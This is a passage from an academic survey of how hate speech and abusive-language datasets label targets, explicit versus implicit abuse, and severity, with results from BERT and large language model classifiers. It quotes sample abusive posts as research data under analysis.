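Zampieri and colleagues present their schema as a way to unite separate research problems. They write that insults to an individual are commonly known as cyberbullying and insults to a group as hate speech. Rosenthal and colleagues define the group label as hate speech aimed at people with a common characteristic. If group insults and hate speech were the same, a model that recognised targets would also recognise hate speech without extra work.

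The type of target does not reliably separate hate speech from cyberbullying. In HatEval, hate speech often targets an individual. Most of its hateful tweets about women would get the label "individual" in OLID and so count as cyberbullying, even when they insult the victim for being a woman.

The other failure is that the group label covers insults to groups that most definitions of hate speech leave out. Rosenthal and colleagues give "Poor sad liberals. No hope for them." as one example of the label. This is contempt for political opponents, which few people would call hate speech. OLID's definition of a group includes political affiliation alongside ethnicity and religion, and half the tweets came from political searches, so its 1,074 attacks on groups may include many such cases. A hate speech detector trained on that label could end up removing rude remarks about conservatives.

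There is a case for including politics. Tonneau and colleagues list "Greens are vermin" among their examples of hateful tweets in *HateDay*, and calling people vermin dehumanises them whether they share a religion or a party. The Gab Hate Corpus, a dataset of posts from the social network Gab, also has political identification among its target labels, next to race, religion and gender. The main argument against including it is that people need to be free to attack political movements harshly, and that they can leave a party more easily than an ethnic group. The choice also affects how much hate speech a study finds, and partly explains why *HateDay* found a higher rate than the 2026 Twitter study.

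### CAD's answer

Annotators do not have to settle this argument if the schema keeps the two kinds of group apart. For the Contextual Abuse Dataset (CAD), Vidgen and colleagues had trained annotators label about 25,000 posts and comments from 16 communities on Reddit. They divided abuse into three categories:

- Identity-directed abuse attacks a group defined by a fundamental social category, such as religion, race, gender, sexuality, nationality, disability or class.
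- Affiliation-directed abuse attacks a group that people join more or less voluntarily, such as a party, a trade union or an occupation.
- Person-directed abuse attacks an identifiable person, with separate labels for abuse to someone in the conversation and abuse about someone outside it.

Under CAD's guidelines, identity-directed abuse includes accusing a group of receiving special treatment, so "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" would probably count.

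Researchers using CAD can merge identity-directed and affiliation-directed abuse if they consider political abuse a form of hate speech, or leave out the affiliation-directed abuse if they don't. OLID's users can't make this choice. CAD contains 2,712 labels for identity-directed abuse and 1,366 for affiliation-directed abuse. If the two were merged, a third of the attacks on groups would be attacks on affiliations, even though Vidgen and colleagues had excluded communities with a clear political ideology.

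The line between identities and affiliations is not always clear. Religions count as identities, yet people convert to and leave them, and some people's politics are more fundamental to them than their nationality. But annotators agreed on these categories about as well as on the rest of the schema. Kappa was 0.45 for affiliations and 0.51 for persons. For identities the paper gives 0.42 in one place and 0.50 in another. These figures do not separate confusion between identities and affiliations from disagreement about whether a post was abusive.

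CAD also allows several labels per post. Of the non-neutral training posts, 10.5% belonged to more than one main category, and OLID's level C would have forced annotators to pick a single label for many of them. CAD's annotators named targets in their own words, producing 1,500 names, which the researchers reduced to 185 and sorted into eight broad types. This takes more work than using a fixed list, but it preserves targets nobody anticipated.

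A post can target someone other than the person it mentions. Donald Trump's supporters use "Orange man bad" to mock his left-wing critics, though the phrase looks like an insult to Trump. CAD's annotators resolved such cases by reading the whole thread and discussing every disagreement with an expert.

### Labels for posts that only look abusive

CAD has two further categories for posts that a detector might easily mistake for abuse. Counter speech challenges someone else's abuse, as in "That's no way to talk to someone!" Non-hateful slurs are slurs that the writer uses without contempt, for instance because the group has reclaimed the word. A schema without these labels groups both kinds of post with other harmless posts, so nobody can measure how often a model wrongly flags them.

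Annotators agreed most on non-hateful slurs (kappa 0.75), probably because a slur is easy to see. They agreed least on counter speech (kappa 0.27), which was rare and required them to judge whether a reply opposed the earlier abuse or quietly supported it.

The models did badly on the finer distinctions. BERT reached an F1 of 0.90 on neutral posts, between 0.41 and 0.46 on the three kinds of abuse, and 0.09 on counter speech. The researchers treated non-hateful slurs as neutral because they had only 149 examples. BERT read each post without its thread, which put it at a disadvantage on counter speech, where the annotators always needed the earlier posts.

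Later users have not always kept the distinctions either. *Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet and Clavel, 2025) used CAD because its annotators had read full conversations, but reduced the dataset's categories to abusive and not abusive. This is reasonable for studying conversations, but it means the target labels contributed nothing to the best model's F1 of 0.76.

### Targets of harmless posts, and targets as words

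OLID's annotators considered the target only after deciding that a tweet was offensive. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, reversed the order. They merged five earlier datasets into a collection of about 300,000 texts, some of them written by a language model, and hired students to label 11,498 by hand. The students first chose which social group each text was about, from 24 options that included "no target". They then decided whether the text was toxic, and finally marked the toxic words.

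In this order, harmless texts about a group also get a target label, so a model can learn that mentioning a group is not the same as attacking it. But about 75% of the texts about Black people are toxic, compared with 33% of those about Native Americans, so a model could still learn to treat mentions of some groups as a sign of toxicity.

The students agreed more about the target (alpha 0.66) than about toxicity (0.56), whereas SOLID's annotators agreed least about the target. This may be because the questions differed. The students had to identify the group a text was about, which takes little judgement when the text names it, as many do. SOLID's annotators had to decide what an insult was aimed at, and sometimes choose between two answers.

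Models from 2024 and early 2025 could also identify the group fairly well. Across the detailed groups, a BERT classifier trained on the data had an F1 of 0.72, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, given only instructions, had 0.70. With eight broader categories, BERT rose to 0.79 but GPT-4o fell to 0.64, partly because it confused "other" and "ethnicity" with "no target". Newer models may do better, but a category like "other", which is defined by what it excludes, is hard to explain in an instruction, just as it was hard to learn from OLID's examples.

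Atil and colleagues found that telling models which group a text was about before asking whether it was toxic made no difference to how well they detected abuse. The target label was more useful for identifying the groups on which a detector performs poorly. Accuracy on toxicity ranged from 41% to 100% depending on the group and the model, although some groups had fewer than ten test texts, too few for a reliable figure.

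All the target labels described so far apply to a whole post. In TBO, an earlier dataset that became one of TRuST's sources, annotators marked the words that refer to the target. Atil and colleagues consider this less useful than general categories, and they are right when the aim is to count attacks on each group, because marked words such as "they" and "those people" could refer to anyone. But marking words can handle a post with two targets and a different insult for each, such as "the senator is a liar and her voters are sheep". A dataset could have both kinds of label, though this would mean more work for annotators.

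TRuST's word-level labels mark which part of a text is toxic but don't identify the target. The median marked passage is one word long, but in a third of the toxic texts the students marked the entire sentence, presumably because no word in it was abusive on its own.

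## Explicit and implicit abuse

Waseem and colleagues would call abuse implicit when a sentence is abusive but none of its individual words are. OLID has no label for implicit abuse. Several later teams added one, but they distinguished explicit from implicit abuse in different ways.

### Five definitions

Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, used two definitions in succession. Under the first, they marked each of OLID's offensive tweets as explicit if it contained a profanity or slur, and as implicit otherwise. None of them was a native speaker of English, so they looked up doubtful expressions in Urban Dictionary, a user-written dictionary of slang. If an abbreviation had any offensive meaning there, they marked the whole tweet as explicit, even when the abbreviation was part of a compliment such as "hot af".

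They then wrote a fuller definition for a new dataset, AbuseEval, in which abuse is explicit if the text has surface evidence of abuse against a target. This evidence can be a profanity, an order ("Go to hell!"), an idiom, or a noun or adjective with a clearly negative connotation. Abuse is implicit if readers have to infer it, for example from sarcasm, a euphemism or an inside joke.

In *Implicitly Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) call abuse implicit if it is conveyed without unambiguously abusive words such as "scum". In practice, they check abusive posts against a lexicon of such words. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) also specify what implicit hate speech contains, defining it as coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm or metaphor, that disparages a protected group or one of its members.

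*Aggression-annotated Corpus of Hindi-English Code-mixed Data* (Kumar, Reganti and colleagues, 2018) had earlier divided Indian tweets and Facebook comments into overtly aggressive, covertly aggressive and non-aggressive. Overt aggression uses aggressive words or certain sentence structures. Covert aggression is an indirect attack, often hidden behind insincere politeness, and includes much satire and many rhetorical questions.

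One of OLID's tweets changes class between these definitions: "He. Is. A. Sociopath. They are incapable of feeling empathy. Period."

| Definition | What makes abuse explicit | Label for the tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Caselli and colleagues, first rule | a profanity or slur | implicit |
| Caselli and colleagues, AbuseEval | surface evidence of abuse against a target | explicit |
| Wiegand and colleagues | an unambiguously abusive word | explicit only if "sociopath" is such a word |
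| ElSherief and colleagues | direct hate, often with a typical keyword | neither, because it attacks no protected group |
| Kumar and colleagues | aggressive words or sentence structures | probably overt |

Caselli and colleagues gave the tweet its AbuseEval label. The other labels follow, with varying certainty, from the wording of the definitions. "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" is an easier case because it would be implicit under all five definitions, as long as annotators judged it abusive.

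Sarcasm causes similar trouble. In Kumar and colleagues' example of overt aggression, the writer tells a student leader it is amazing that a political "gang" contested 31 seats in Delhi and won its "freedom" with 51 votes in total. Under the other definitions, such sarcasm is typical of implicit abuse. Their example of covert aggression is a question about whether an "anti-national" can get bail. That noun has a clearly negative connotation, so AbuseEval's annotators might well have labelled the question explicit.

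The definition also changes how much of a dataset counts as explicit. Of OLID's 4,400 offensive training tweets, 66% are explicit if a profanity or slur is enough, 54% if Wiegand and colleagues' lexicon is used, and 46% in AbuseEval. AbuseEval has the lowest share, even though it accepts more kinds of evidence, because its annotators judged many of the tweets not abusive.

### How AbuseEval's annotators decided

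AbuseEval's definition of abuse is narrower than OLID's definition of offence. The writer must use hurtful language to insult or offend another person or a group, so swearing at nobody does not count. The guidelines take the form of a decision tree, which in outline runs as follows:

1. Is the tweet a complete, intelligible utterance? If not, it counts as abusive only if its hashtags are abusive, and then as explicit.
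2. Is the abuse only inside a quotation, with no sign that the writer agrees with it? If so, the tweet is not abusive.
3. Does the writer use a profanity, an order, a declaration such as "I hate her" or a clearly negative word against a target? If so, the abuse is explicit.
4. Does the writer suggest the abuse through sarcasm, irony or a rhetorical question? If so, it is implicit.
5. Any other tweet is not abusive, and neither is one that annotators cannot interpret without its context.

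A tweet that breaks off after "you f\*\*\*ing" fails the first test, because the next word could be "genius" or "idiot". "I miss you b\*tch!!" contains a profanity, so it was explicit under the earlier rule. In AbuseEval it is not abusive, because nobody can tell from the tweet alone whether it is a threat or a greeting between friends. Caselli and colleagues chose this cautious default to avoid penalising the slang of particular communities. As a result, "not abusive" covers both harmless tweets and tweets that nobody could judge. Kumar and colleagues similarly had annotators label a comment non-aggressive if they did not understand it.

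Three of the researchers tested the guidelines on 100 tweets. All three chose the same label for 63 of them, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.61. Two of them agreed on 88 tweets, but the third agreed with one of them on only 67 and with the other on 70. They discussed their disagreements and labelled the same 100 tweets again, which raised kappa to 0.86. This higher kappa is poor evidence for the guidelines, because the annotators had already talked through the answers. The initial 0.61 is a better guide to how the guidelines would work on new tweets, though it may be too high because the annotators also wrote the paper.

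Many of the disagreements were about the boundary between criticism and implicit abuse. One tweet said that gun control should mean keeping firearms away from thieves and children. One annotator labeled it implicit abuse and the other two labeled it not abusive, but after the discussion the final label was "implicit". The tweet is sarcastic, but it is hard to see whom it insults.

Four annotators who applied Kumar and colleagues' three labels to about 500 texts reached an alpha of only 0.49. The team considered this too low and tightened its definitions. *Benchmarking Aggression Identification in Social Media* (Kumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest later that year that used the same labels. Its training and validation data covered Hindi and English, with 15,000 Facebook posts and comments in each language.

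### What changed in OLID

| OLID's 4,400 offensive training tweets | Explicit | Implicit | Not abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 2,901 | 1,499 | (no such label) |
| AbuseEval | 2,023 | 726 | 1,651 |

More than a third of the tweets that OLID's crowdworkers found offensive, 1,651 in all, are not abusive in AbuseEval. Untargeted swearing explains only some of these, since OLID's annotators marked just 330 as untargeted. The other 1,321 have a target in OLID, so they presumably include quotations, criticism that fell short of abuse, and tweets that made no sense without their context. Another 194 tweets are abusive in AbuseEval but labeled "untargeted" in OLID, although abuse in AbuseEval always has a target.

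Caselli and colleagues relabelled only the tweets that OLID's annotators had found offensive and carried over the other 8,840 as not abusive. Crowdworkers probably miss implicit abuse more often than explicit abuse. If so, some implicit abuse remains among those 8,840 tweets, and the count of 726 implicitly abusive tweets is too low.

Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups*, had five annotators label all 798 implicit tweets from the training and test data. By majority vote, they labelled 395 as attacks on an identity group (which here includes political parties and professions), 393 as abusive in some other way, and only 10 as not abusive. Kappa for this three-way choice was 0.54. The result supports Caselli and colleagues' view that the tweets are abusive, although the annotators probably knew that others had already labelled them abusive.

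Parent and colleagues also recorded whether each attack on a group named the group or only implied it. The group was named in 350 cases and implied in 25. In most of these tweets, then, the target is explicit and only the insult is implicit, the reverse of "Gas the skypes".

Some tweets in the implicit class perhaps do not belong there. One congratulates a "girl" on "Great Gun Control!" and her steady hand, and links to something the annotators could not see. The annotators disagreed about this tweet and used all three labels. Under AbuseEval's own rule for tweets that need missing context, it should have been labelled "not abusive".

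### What models learned from AbuseEval

Caselli and colleagues used their first set of labels to estimate how well a perfect list of profanities and slurs would do on OLID. In the test set, 154 of the 240 offensive tweets (64%) contain such a word. The list's F1 on offensive tweets would be 0.78, about three points above the best system in OffensEval 2019. The estimate assumes that no harmless tweet contains a listed word, which is not quite true, but it still suggests that OLID largely tests whether systems can recognise swear words.

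AbuseEval's labels depend less on offensive words than OLID's do. A list of 861 offensive words had a macro-F1 of 0.722 on OLID's labels and 0.657 on AbuseEval's, where BERT reached 0.716. Some of the list's drop is expected because abusive tweets are rarer than offensive ones.

BERT did much worse when it also had to separate explicit from implicit abuse. Its recall was 0.51 on explicit tweets but only 0.10 on implicit ones, or about seven of the 72 implicit tweets in the test set. Less than a quarter of its "implicit" predictions were correct. Only 5% of the training tweets were implicit, which must have lowered its performance. Under the first rule, which gave BERT twice as many implicit examples, recall on implicit abuse was still only 0.23.

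Caselli and colleagues then tested whether the new labels would help with a different task. They trained BERT separately on three datasets and tested each version on HatEval's English tweets about women and immigrants. For this test, they merged explicit and implicit abuse into one class.

| Training data | Macro-F1 on HatEval | Recall on hateful tweets | Recall on other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
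| HatEval itself | 0.514 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| OLID | 0.528 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| AbuseEval | 0.591 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

On HatEval's test set, the model trained on AbuseEval outperformed even the one trained on HatEval's own training data. The recall figures show that the HatEval model flagged nearly everything, while the AbuseEval model raised far fewer false alarms but missed half of the hate speech. This suggests that the gain came from relabelling 1,651 tweets as not abusive. The explicitness label did not contribute, because the explicit and implicit classes had been merged. Caselli and colleagues concluded that AbuseEval's labels capture abuse, including hate speech, that is missing from OLID, but this cannot be right, since every tweet labelled abusive in AbuseEval was already labelled offensive in OLID.

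### Six kinds of implicit hate

AbuseEval's 726 examples were too few to show what implicit abuse consists of. For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief and colleagues turned to tweets by United States hate groups, expecting to find more implicit abuse there. They collected 4.7 million tweets posted between 2015 and 2017 from the three most-followed accounts in each of eight ideological clusters, such as neo-Nazi and anti-Muslim groups.

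They then filtered out explicit hate. They kept tweets with words typical of each ideology, removed those that HateSonar, the classifier of Davidson and colleagues, labeled offensive, and then removed any containing a word from either of two public lists of swear words and hate terms. The dataset therefore cannot be used to estimate how common implicit hate is, even among these groups.

Three crowdworkers labelled each remaining tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. All three agreed on 46% of the tweets, and at least two agreed on 95%. By majority vote, 13,291 tweets were not hateful, 4,909 were implicitly hateful and 933 were explicitly hateful. The filter had already removed every tweet with a listed word, so people evidently see some hate as explicit even without one. This counts against any definition based on words alone.

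Next, ElSherief and colleagues divided the implicit tweets into six classes. Crowdworkers agreed less than 30% of the time, so the team trained three research assistants over seven practice rounds. The assistants' kappa was 0.61 on the next 150 tweets and 0.55 on another 150 halfway through the work. With samples this small, the drop may be due to chance. More important, each assistant labelled a separate part of the data, so nobody checked most of the labels. The assistants also judged 756 tweets not hateful, 15% of those the crowdworkers had labelled implicit hate.

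| Class | What the tweet does | Tweets at first | After expansion | Missed by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | presents the majority as the real victim of racism | 1,455 | 1,538 | 30% |
| Incitement | celebrates the writer's own group, or a hateful group or ideology | 1,176 | 1,269 | 36% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | links a group to crime, terrorism or another bad trait, or denies history | 1,032 | 1,133 | 23% |
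| Inferiority | implies that one group is worth less than another | 241 | 863 | 12% |
| Irony | demeans a group through sarcasm, humour or satire | 134 | 797 | 9% |
| Threats | implies harm or a loss of rights or opportunities | 57 | 666 | 6% |

The team expanded the dataset to give models more examples of the three rare classes. They used a BERT model trained on the first labels to find likely examples among hundreds of thousands of unlabelled tweets, and added posts from two other datasets. The assistants labelled both groups. Each of the final 6,346 tweets also has a short written statement of what it implies.

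The last column gives the share of each class that the best detector misclassified as harmless. The gap between threats and incitement may reflect how the examples were collected rather than how hard each class is to detect. The three classes with the lowest error rates are the three that the team expanded, and more than 90% of the threats came from the expansion. A model had selected many of the added tweets because it could already detect them. ElSherief and colleagues warn that such examples may be easier, and that posts from other datasets may contain telltale patterns. The error rates for the other three classes are probably a fairer measure of how often BERT missed implicit hate.

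The best version of BERT reached an F1 of 0.70 at separating implicit hate from harmless tweets, compared with 0.64 for the best model based on word counts. Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, scored 0.55 without training on this data. HateSonar scored 0.44, but the comparison is unfair because the team had used HateSonar to remove tweets that it flagged as offensive.

BERT chose among the six classes with a macro-F1 of 0.59 and an accuracy of 64%. The annotators' kappa of between 0.55 and 0.61 would mean that two of them chose the same class for roughly two-thirds of the tweets, so BERT matched the label about as often as a second trained annotator would have. A much higher score might only mean that a model had learned the habits of the three annotators.

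ElSherief and colleagues read 100 hateful tweets that the detector had missed. In 25, the hate came from how the tweet framed a group or person, as in a headline about three convicted Muslims that could be plain news if another account posted it. Nineteen expressed hate by linking two harmless statements, such as "I like him and he's white". Another 15 used coded symbols such as the triple brackets that mark a name as Jewish. The detector's false positives often mentioned Jews or Black people without attacking them.

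### One phenomenon or a remainder?

A reader needs different knowledge to catch each of those mistakes. Anyone who has seen the brackets explained once can decode them, but judging the headline requires knowing who posted it and why. The two tweets share only the lack of an abusive word, so implicit abuse may be just what remains after the explicit cases are removed, rather than a category of its own.

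Wiegand and colleagues looked into this by reading 500 posts from each of five datasets. Each post was labeled abusive but contained no word from the lexicon. The table shows the average for the five datasets, along with figures for OLID and Social Bias Frames, which includes jokes from Reddit.

| Kind of post | Average | OLID | Social Bias Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group shown as perpetrators of crimes or other wrongs | 15.0% | 15.2% | 2.4% |
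| Other stereotypes | 12.4% | 14.2% | 2.0% |
| Jokes | 8.7% | 0.0% | 40.8% |
| Six rarer kinds, such as euphemisms and dehumanisation | 8.7% | 10.8% | 4.4% |
| Other abuse that requires world knowledge | 16.8% | 2.4% | 28.4% |
| Unknown | 23.9% | 23.0% | 11.0% |
| Explicit, but with a word missing from the lexicon | 14.5% | 34.4% | 10.0% |

On this evidence, implicit abuse looks much more like a leftover category than a single phenomenon. Two in five of the posts are in the "other" and "unknown" rows. The unknown posts include some as short as "Ouch!" and many whose meaning depends on a missing link or picture. The contents of the class also vary with the source of the posts, since jokes dominate one dataset and are absent from another. A model trained on Social Bias Frames to detect implicit abuse may mainly learn to recognise jokes that consist of a question and a punchline.

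The last row shows that part of the remainder is explicit. If a third of OLID's supposedly implicit tweets contain an abusive word that the lexicon lacks, then about 70% of its offensive tweets are explicit, not 54%. That is close to the 66% that Caselli and colleagues counted by hand.

Wiegand and colleagues therefore argue for a separate dataset and classifier for each subtype, and another model to combine the results. Their main reason is that with a narrow subtype, researchers can choose harmless sentences that resemble the abusive ones in everything except the abuse. In Social Bias Frames, by contrast, 94% of the posts that mention Jews and 67% of those that mention women are abusive, so a model can do well by treating the mention of a group as abuse.

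Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2022) studied one subtype of implicit abuse in *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*. They collected 2,221 English sentences in which gay people, Jews, Muslims or women do something negative. "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms" is abusive and "Women dread return of Taliban overseas" is not, although both have the same form and a negative verb.

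One of their cues is whether a sentence makes a general claim or reports a single event, because stereotypes are general. Another is whether the verb presents its subject as a wrongdoer. To find such verbs without asking people to write new abuse of real groups, the team asked crowdworkers to write sentences about the misdeeds of an invented people. For 165 of 500 verbs, a majority of the workers managed to write such a sentence.

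The majority vote of five crowdworkers on whether a sentence was abusive matched the judgement of one of the researchers with a kappa of 0.87. This is far higher than the figures for AbuseEval's first round and Latent Hatred, although a vote of five is steadier than a single annotator, and short sentences without context leave less to disagree about. Narrowing the question seems to make it answerable. But Parent and colleagues doubt that a model trained on sentences with nearly identical structure would work on ordinary tweets, and built their dataset partly to test this. There is also no obvious way to build a classifier for "unknown", so even a complete set of specialist classifiers would leave a gap.

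ElSherief and colleagues' taxonomy seems to have no such gap, since only 1.4% of the original implicit tweets ended up under "other". That may be because its classes are broad and fit the hate groups they came from. White grievance, for example, would not suit insults between gamers. The classes also mix what a tweet claims with how it makes the claim. The example given for irony is a tweet that pretends horror that Disney will have to hire Americans, which is also a grievance. An annotator who can give only one label has to decide whether the tone or the complaint matters more, and such choices probably explain some of the assistants' disagreement.

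*An integrated explicit and implicit offensive language taxonomy* (Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk, Bączkowska and colleagues, 2023) combines explicit and implicit offence in one system. The linguists revised OLID's hierarchy into 17 subcategories of offensive language on four levels and added a taxonomy of implicit offence with its own levels. Any type of offence, such as an insult or a threat, can therefore be described as explicit or implicit. They illustrated the categories with posts from existing English datasets and checked them with word embeddings. This check can show that the categories differ in meaning, but not that annotators can tell them apart in a tweet.

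Their survey also shows how little data there was to build on. It lists about 30 datasets and marks only six entries as distinguishing implicit from explicit offence. Annotators for two of the six, OLID and the OffensEval contests, never labelled that distinction.

Both proposals would replace the single label "implicit" with more specific labels, and for annotation this agreement matters more than their differences. The single label is useful for finding where a detector fails, as with BERT's recall of 0.10, but it is too mixed a category for a model to learn.

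### Results from large language models

Large language models have improved only modestly on BERT's results on Latent Hatred, even though their broader training might be expected to help with implicit abuse. They were trained on far more text about history, politics and slang, whereas BERT learned about abuse mainly from the examples that researchers gave it. In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé III (2025) gave several models the label definitions and asked each to explain its answer, and they also trained smaller models on the data. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

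| Model | Not hate, implicit or explicit | Six classes of implicit hate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, definitions only | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-chat, definitions only | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5-chat, with 16-shot examples | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 256 examples per class | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on all the data | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| ModernBERT, trained on all the data | 0.61 | 0.64 |

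Llama 3.1 8B is a small model that anyone can download, and ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, is smaller still. Both matched or beat OpenAI's much larger models once they were trained on enough labelled tweets. The version of Llama with 256 examples per class had an advantage because the team first trained it on a general collection of abusive posts with explanations. They then trained it to prefer explanations of the correct label to those of a wrong one.

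The first column averages scores for three classes, one of which is explicit hate that a filter meant to remove it had missed. A model with a sensible idea of "explicit" could easily disagree with those labels, and the average does not show how much of the implicit hate each model found, so it cannot establish that GPT-5-chat understands implicit hate less well than GPT-4.1. In the second column, the two OpenAI models given only definitions score about the same as BERT did in 2021, although the test tweets were different. Because the trained assistants disagreed so often, such scores may depend as much on the labels as on the models. This also applies to newer models, which may score higher but will be tested against the same labels.

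*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also returns to the idea of subtypes, dividing comments into three groups by what a reader needs to know to understand them. The meaning of shallow comments is easy to see, even without a slur. Targeted comments allude to a person, place or event; one example is a joke about the Atlantic that only makes sense to somebody who knows that slave traders threw people overboard. Context-dependent comments could be sincere or mocking, such as one that calls a woman "brave" for wearing something.

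Their system first sorts each comment into one of these groups, a task it learned from only five examples per group. A small model then judges the shallow comments. For targeted comments, a large language model explains the allusion, and a small model uses that explanation to judge the comment. A large model judges the context-dependent comments by following written instructions that it has revised based on its errors.

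On two English and two Chinese datasets, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and LLaMA3 with a plain prompt did worse than methods that added explanations, extra data or structured argument to a large model. Their own system did best on most measures. This suggests that detection sometimes needs more information rather than a better classifier, although results from GPT-4, a 2023 model, are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The comparison also favours their system somewhat, because its component for targeted comments continues training on the test comments, using its own predictions as labels.

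## How severe: ordered levels and continuous scales

A schema needs a separate question to record how severe a post is, with answers that run from less to more severe. Neither the post's target nor its explicitness shows its severity.

### Three ordered scales

*Guidelines for the Fine-Grained Analysis of Cyberbullying* (Van Hee, Verhoeven and colleagues, 2015) tells annotators to score every post for harmfulness from 0 to 2. A 0 means no sign of cyberbullying, a 1 means some sign, such as a remark about somebody's "horse teeth", and a 2 means serious signs, such as serious threats, sexual demands or incitement to suicide. A rumour that the victim's father molests them also gets a 1, although it would probably hurt far more than the remark about teeth.

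Victims' posts get scores too. The guidelines give a score of 1 to "Why are you guys so mean? What did I do wrong?" because the post is part of a bullying episode. Anyone who uses the scores to find bullies also needs the separate label for the author's role, or they will flag victims too.

Sanguinetti, Poletto and colleagues (2018), in *An Italian Twitter Corpus of Hate Speech against Immigrants*, labelled 6,009 tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. Besides yes-or-no hate speech, they recorded aggressiveness, offensiveness, irony and stereotypes, and rated the intensity of hate speech by how far it incites people:

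| Degree | What the tweet does |
|---|---|
| 0 | contains no hate speech |
| 1 | ascribes a bad quality to the group, often through a stereotype |
| 2 | dehumanises the group, or presents its basic rights as unfair privileges |
| 3 | justifies violence or discrimination, or wishes for it, without taking responsibility |
| 4 | calls for violence or discrimination, with the writer ready to take part |

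Pairs of experts reached a kappa of 0.45 on hate speech but only 0.21 on intensity, the lowest of the six labels. Plain kappa counts ratings of 1 and 2 as a complete disagreement, so the experts may have agreed more closely than the 0.21 indicates. But Sanguinetti and colleagues also found a problem with how the scale orders messages. After a singer spoke up for migrants, one writer asked for her address and offered to bring her "a dozen at least". Another demanded a ban on Islam, the destruction of mosques and the deportation of all Muslims. Under the guidelines, the first message is more intense because its writer promises to act in person. The researchers suggest a simpler scale, perhaps with only two levels.

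In *HateBR*, Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) tried to measure severity by counting offensive expressions. Their dataset has 7,000 comments from the Instagram accounts of six Brazilian politicians, and half of the comments are offensive. An offensive comment is "highly" offensive if it contains a string of swear words or at least three pejorative expressions (778 comments), "moderately" offensive if it contains two pejorative expressions (1,044) and "slightly" offensive otherwise (1,678).

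Annotators agreed less on a comment's level (average kappa 0.47) than on whether it was offensive (0.75), even though the level is set by counting offensive expressions. One reason may be that implicit expressions count too, so annotators have to agree on what a comment implies. "Go back to the cage", for example, counts because it implies that a politician is a criminal. Counting also leaves out how severe each insult is, so a death threat with one insult in it would be slightly offensive, while a comment that calls a minister lazy, lying and useless would be highly offensive.

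These scales rank posts by different criteria (the seriousness of bullying, incitement or the number of insults), so researchers can't merge the datasets by matching the numbers.

### Cut-offs and averages

An ordered label gives moderators more than two options. A platform could remove posts at the top of the scale, send those in the middle to a human moderator and leave the rest alone. It could later move either boundary without relabeling the posts.

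The share of posts labelled as hate speech can depend heavily on where the boundary is set. Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Hate Speech*, had crowdworkers label 4,000 Italian tweets in several ways. With a yes-or-no question, 16% of the tweets counted as hate speech. The team also used a scale from +1 for positive tweets to −3 for open incitement, and averaged each tweet's ratings. With a cut-off at −0.5, 25% of the tweets counted as hate speech. At −1 the share was 10%, and at −1.5 it was under 4%.

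Averaging such ratings is common but questionable, because the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Suppose three annotators rate post A 2, 2 and 2, and post B 1, 1 and 3. The averages are 2 and 1.67, so A looks worse. If the researchers had numbered the top level 6 instead of 3, because a call to violence is so much worse than an insult, the order of the levels would be the same, but B's average would be 2.67 and B would look worse. Poletto and colleagues acknowledge that the steps of their own scale may be uneven.

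They also tested best-worst scaling, which needs no numbered levels. Annotators see four tweets at a time and pick the most and the least hateful. Each tweet appears in four sets, and its score is the share of those sets in which annotators picked it as most hateful minus the share in which they picked it as least hateful. A simple classifier trained on these labels reached a macro-F1 of 0.644, compared with 0.627 for the yes-or-no labels and at most 0.594 for the rating scale.

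This small lead may have little to do with better labels. It came from a cut-off that classed 45% of the tweets as hateful, and a common class is easier to learn than a rare one. With a cut-off that classed 13% as hateful, closer to the share under yes-or-no labelling, the score was 0.601. The method was also the most expensive. Its scores are relative, so the most hateful tweet in a harmless collection would still score near 1.

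### Ten questions instead of one

In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020, since revised), Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues wanted a scale on which equal distances represent equal differences, as on a thermometer. Their project, Measuring Hate Speech, starts from a theory with eight levels. The table gives one of their example comments for each level, with its score on the finished scale.

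| Level | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5: genocidal | demands that everyone of an Asian group in Los Angeles be "deported or killed" | 2.69 |
| 4: violence | threatens to hang a Black person | 2.55 |
| 3: dehumanisation | calls an Asian group "human cockroaches" | 1.51 |
| 2: hostility | swears at a "useless immigrant" to learn the language | 1.18 |
| 1: bias | "They are arabs. Do you need any other explanations?" | 0.90 |
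| 0: neutral | tells somebody to get a job in a sports shop | −0.50 |
| −1: supportive | mentions being bisexual and offers to listen to anyone who needs a friend | −2.99 |
| −2: counter speech | argues that a Muslim is very unlikely to shoot anyone in America | −0.82 |

Annotators name the identity groups a comment is about and then answer ten questions, rather than choosing a level themselves. The questions cover the comment's sentiment, whether it respects, insults, humiliates or dehumanises the group, whether it ranks the group as inferior or superior, whether it attacks or defends the group, whether it calls for violence or for mass killing, and whether it is hate speech. Most questions have five possible answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An annotator might mark "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" as disrespectful and ranking women as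 inferior, but would strongly disagree that it calls for violence. These answers would probably put the comment's score near the "bias" level.

The dataset has 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, rated by 11,143 annotators in the United States. Each annotator received 26 comments, and about four people rated a typical comment. Six of the 26 came from a small reference set that hundreds of people rated. These overlaps allow the model to compare two annotators even when they share no other comments.

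### How the Rasch model turns answers into a score

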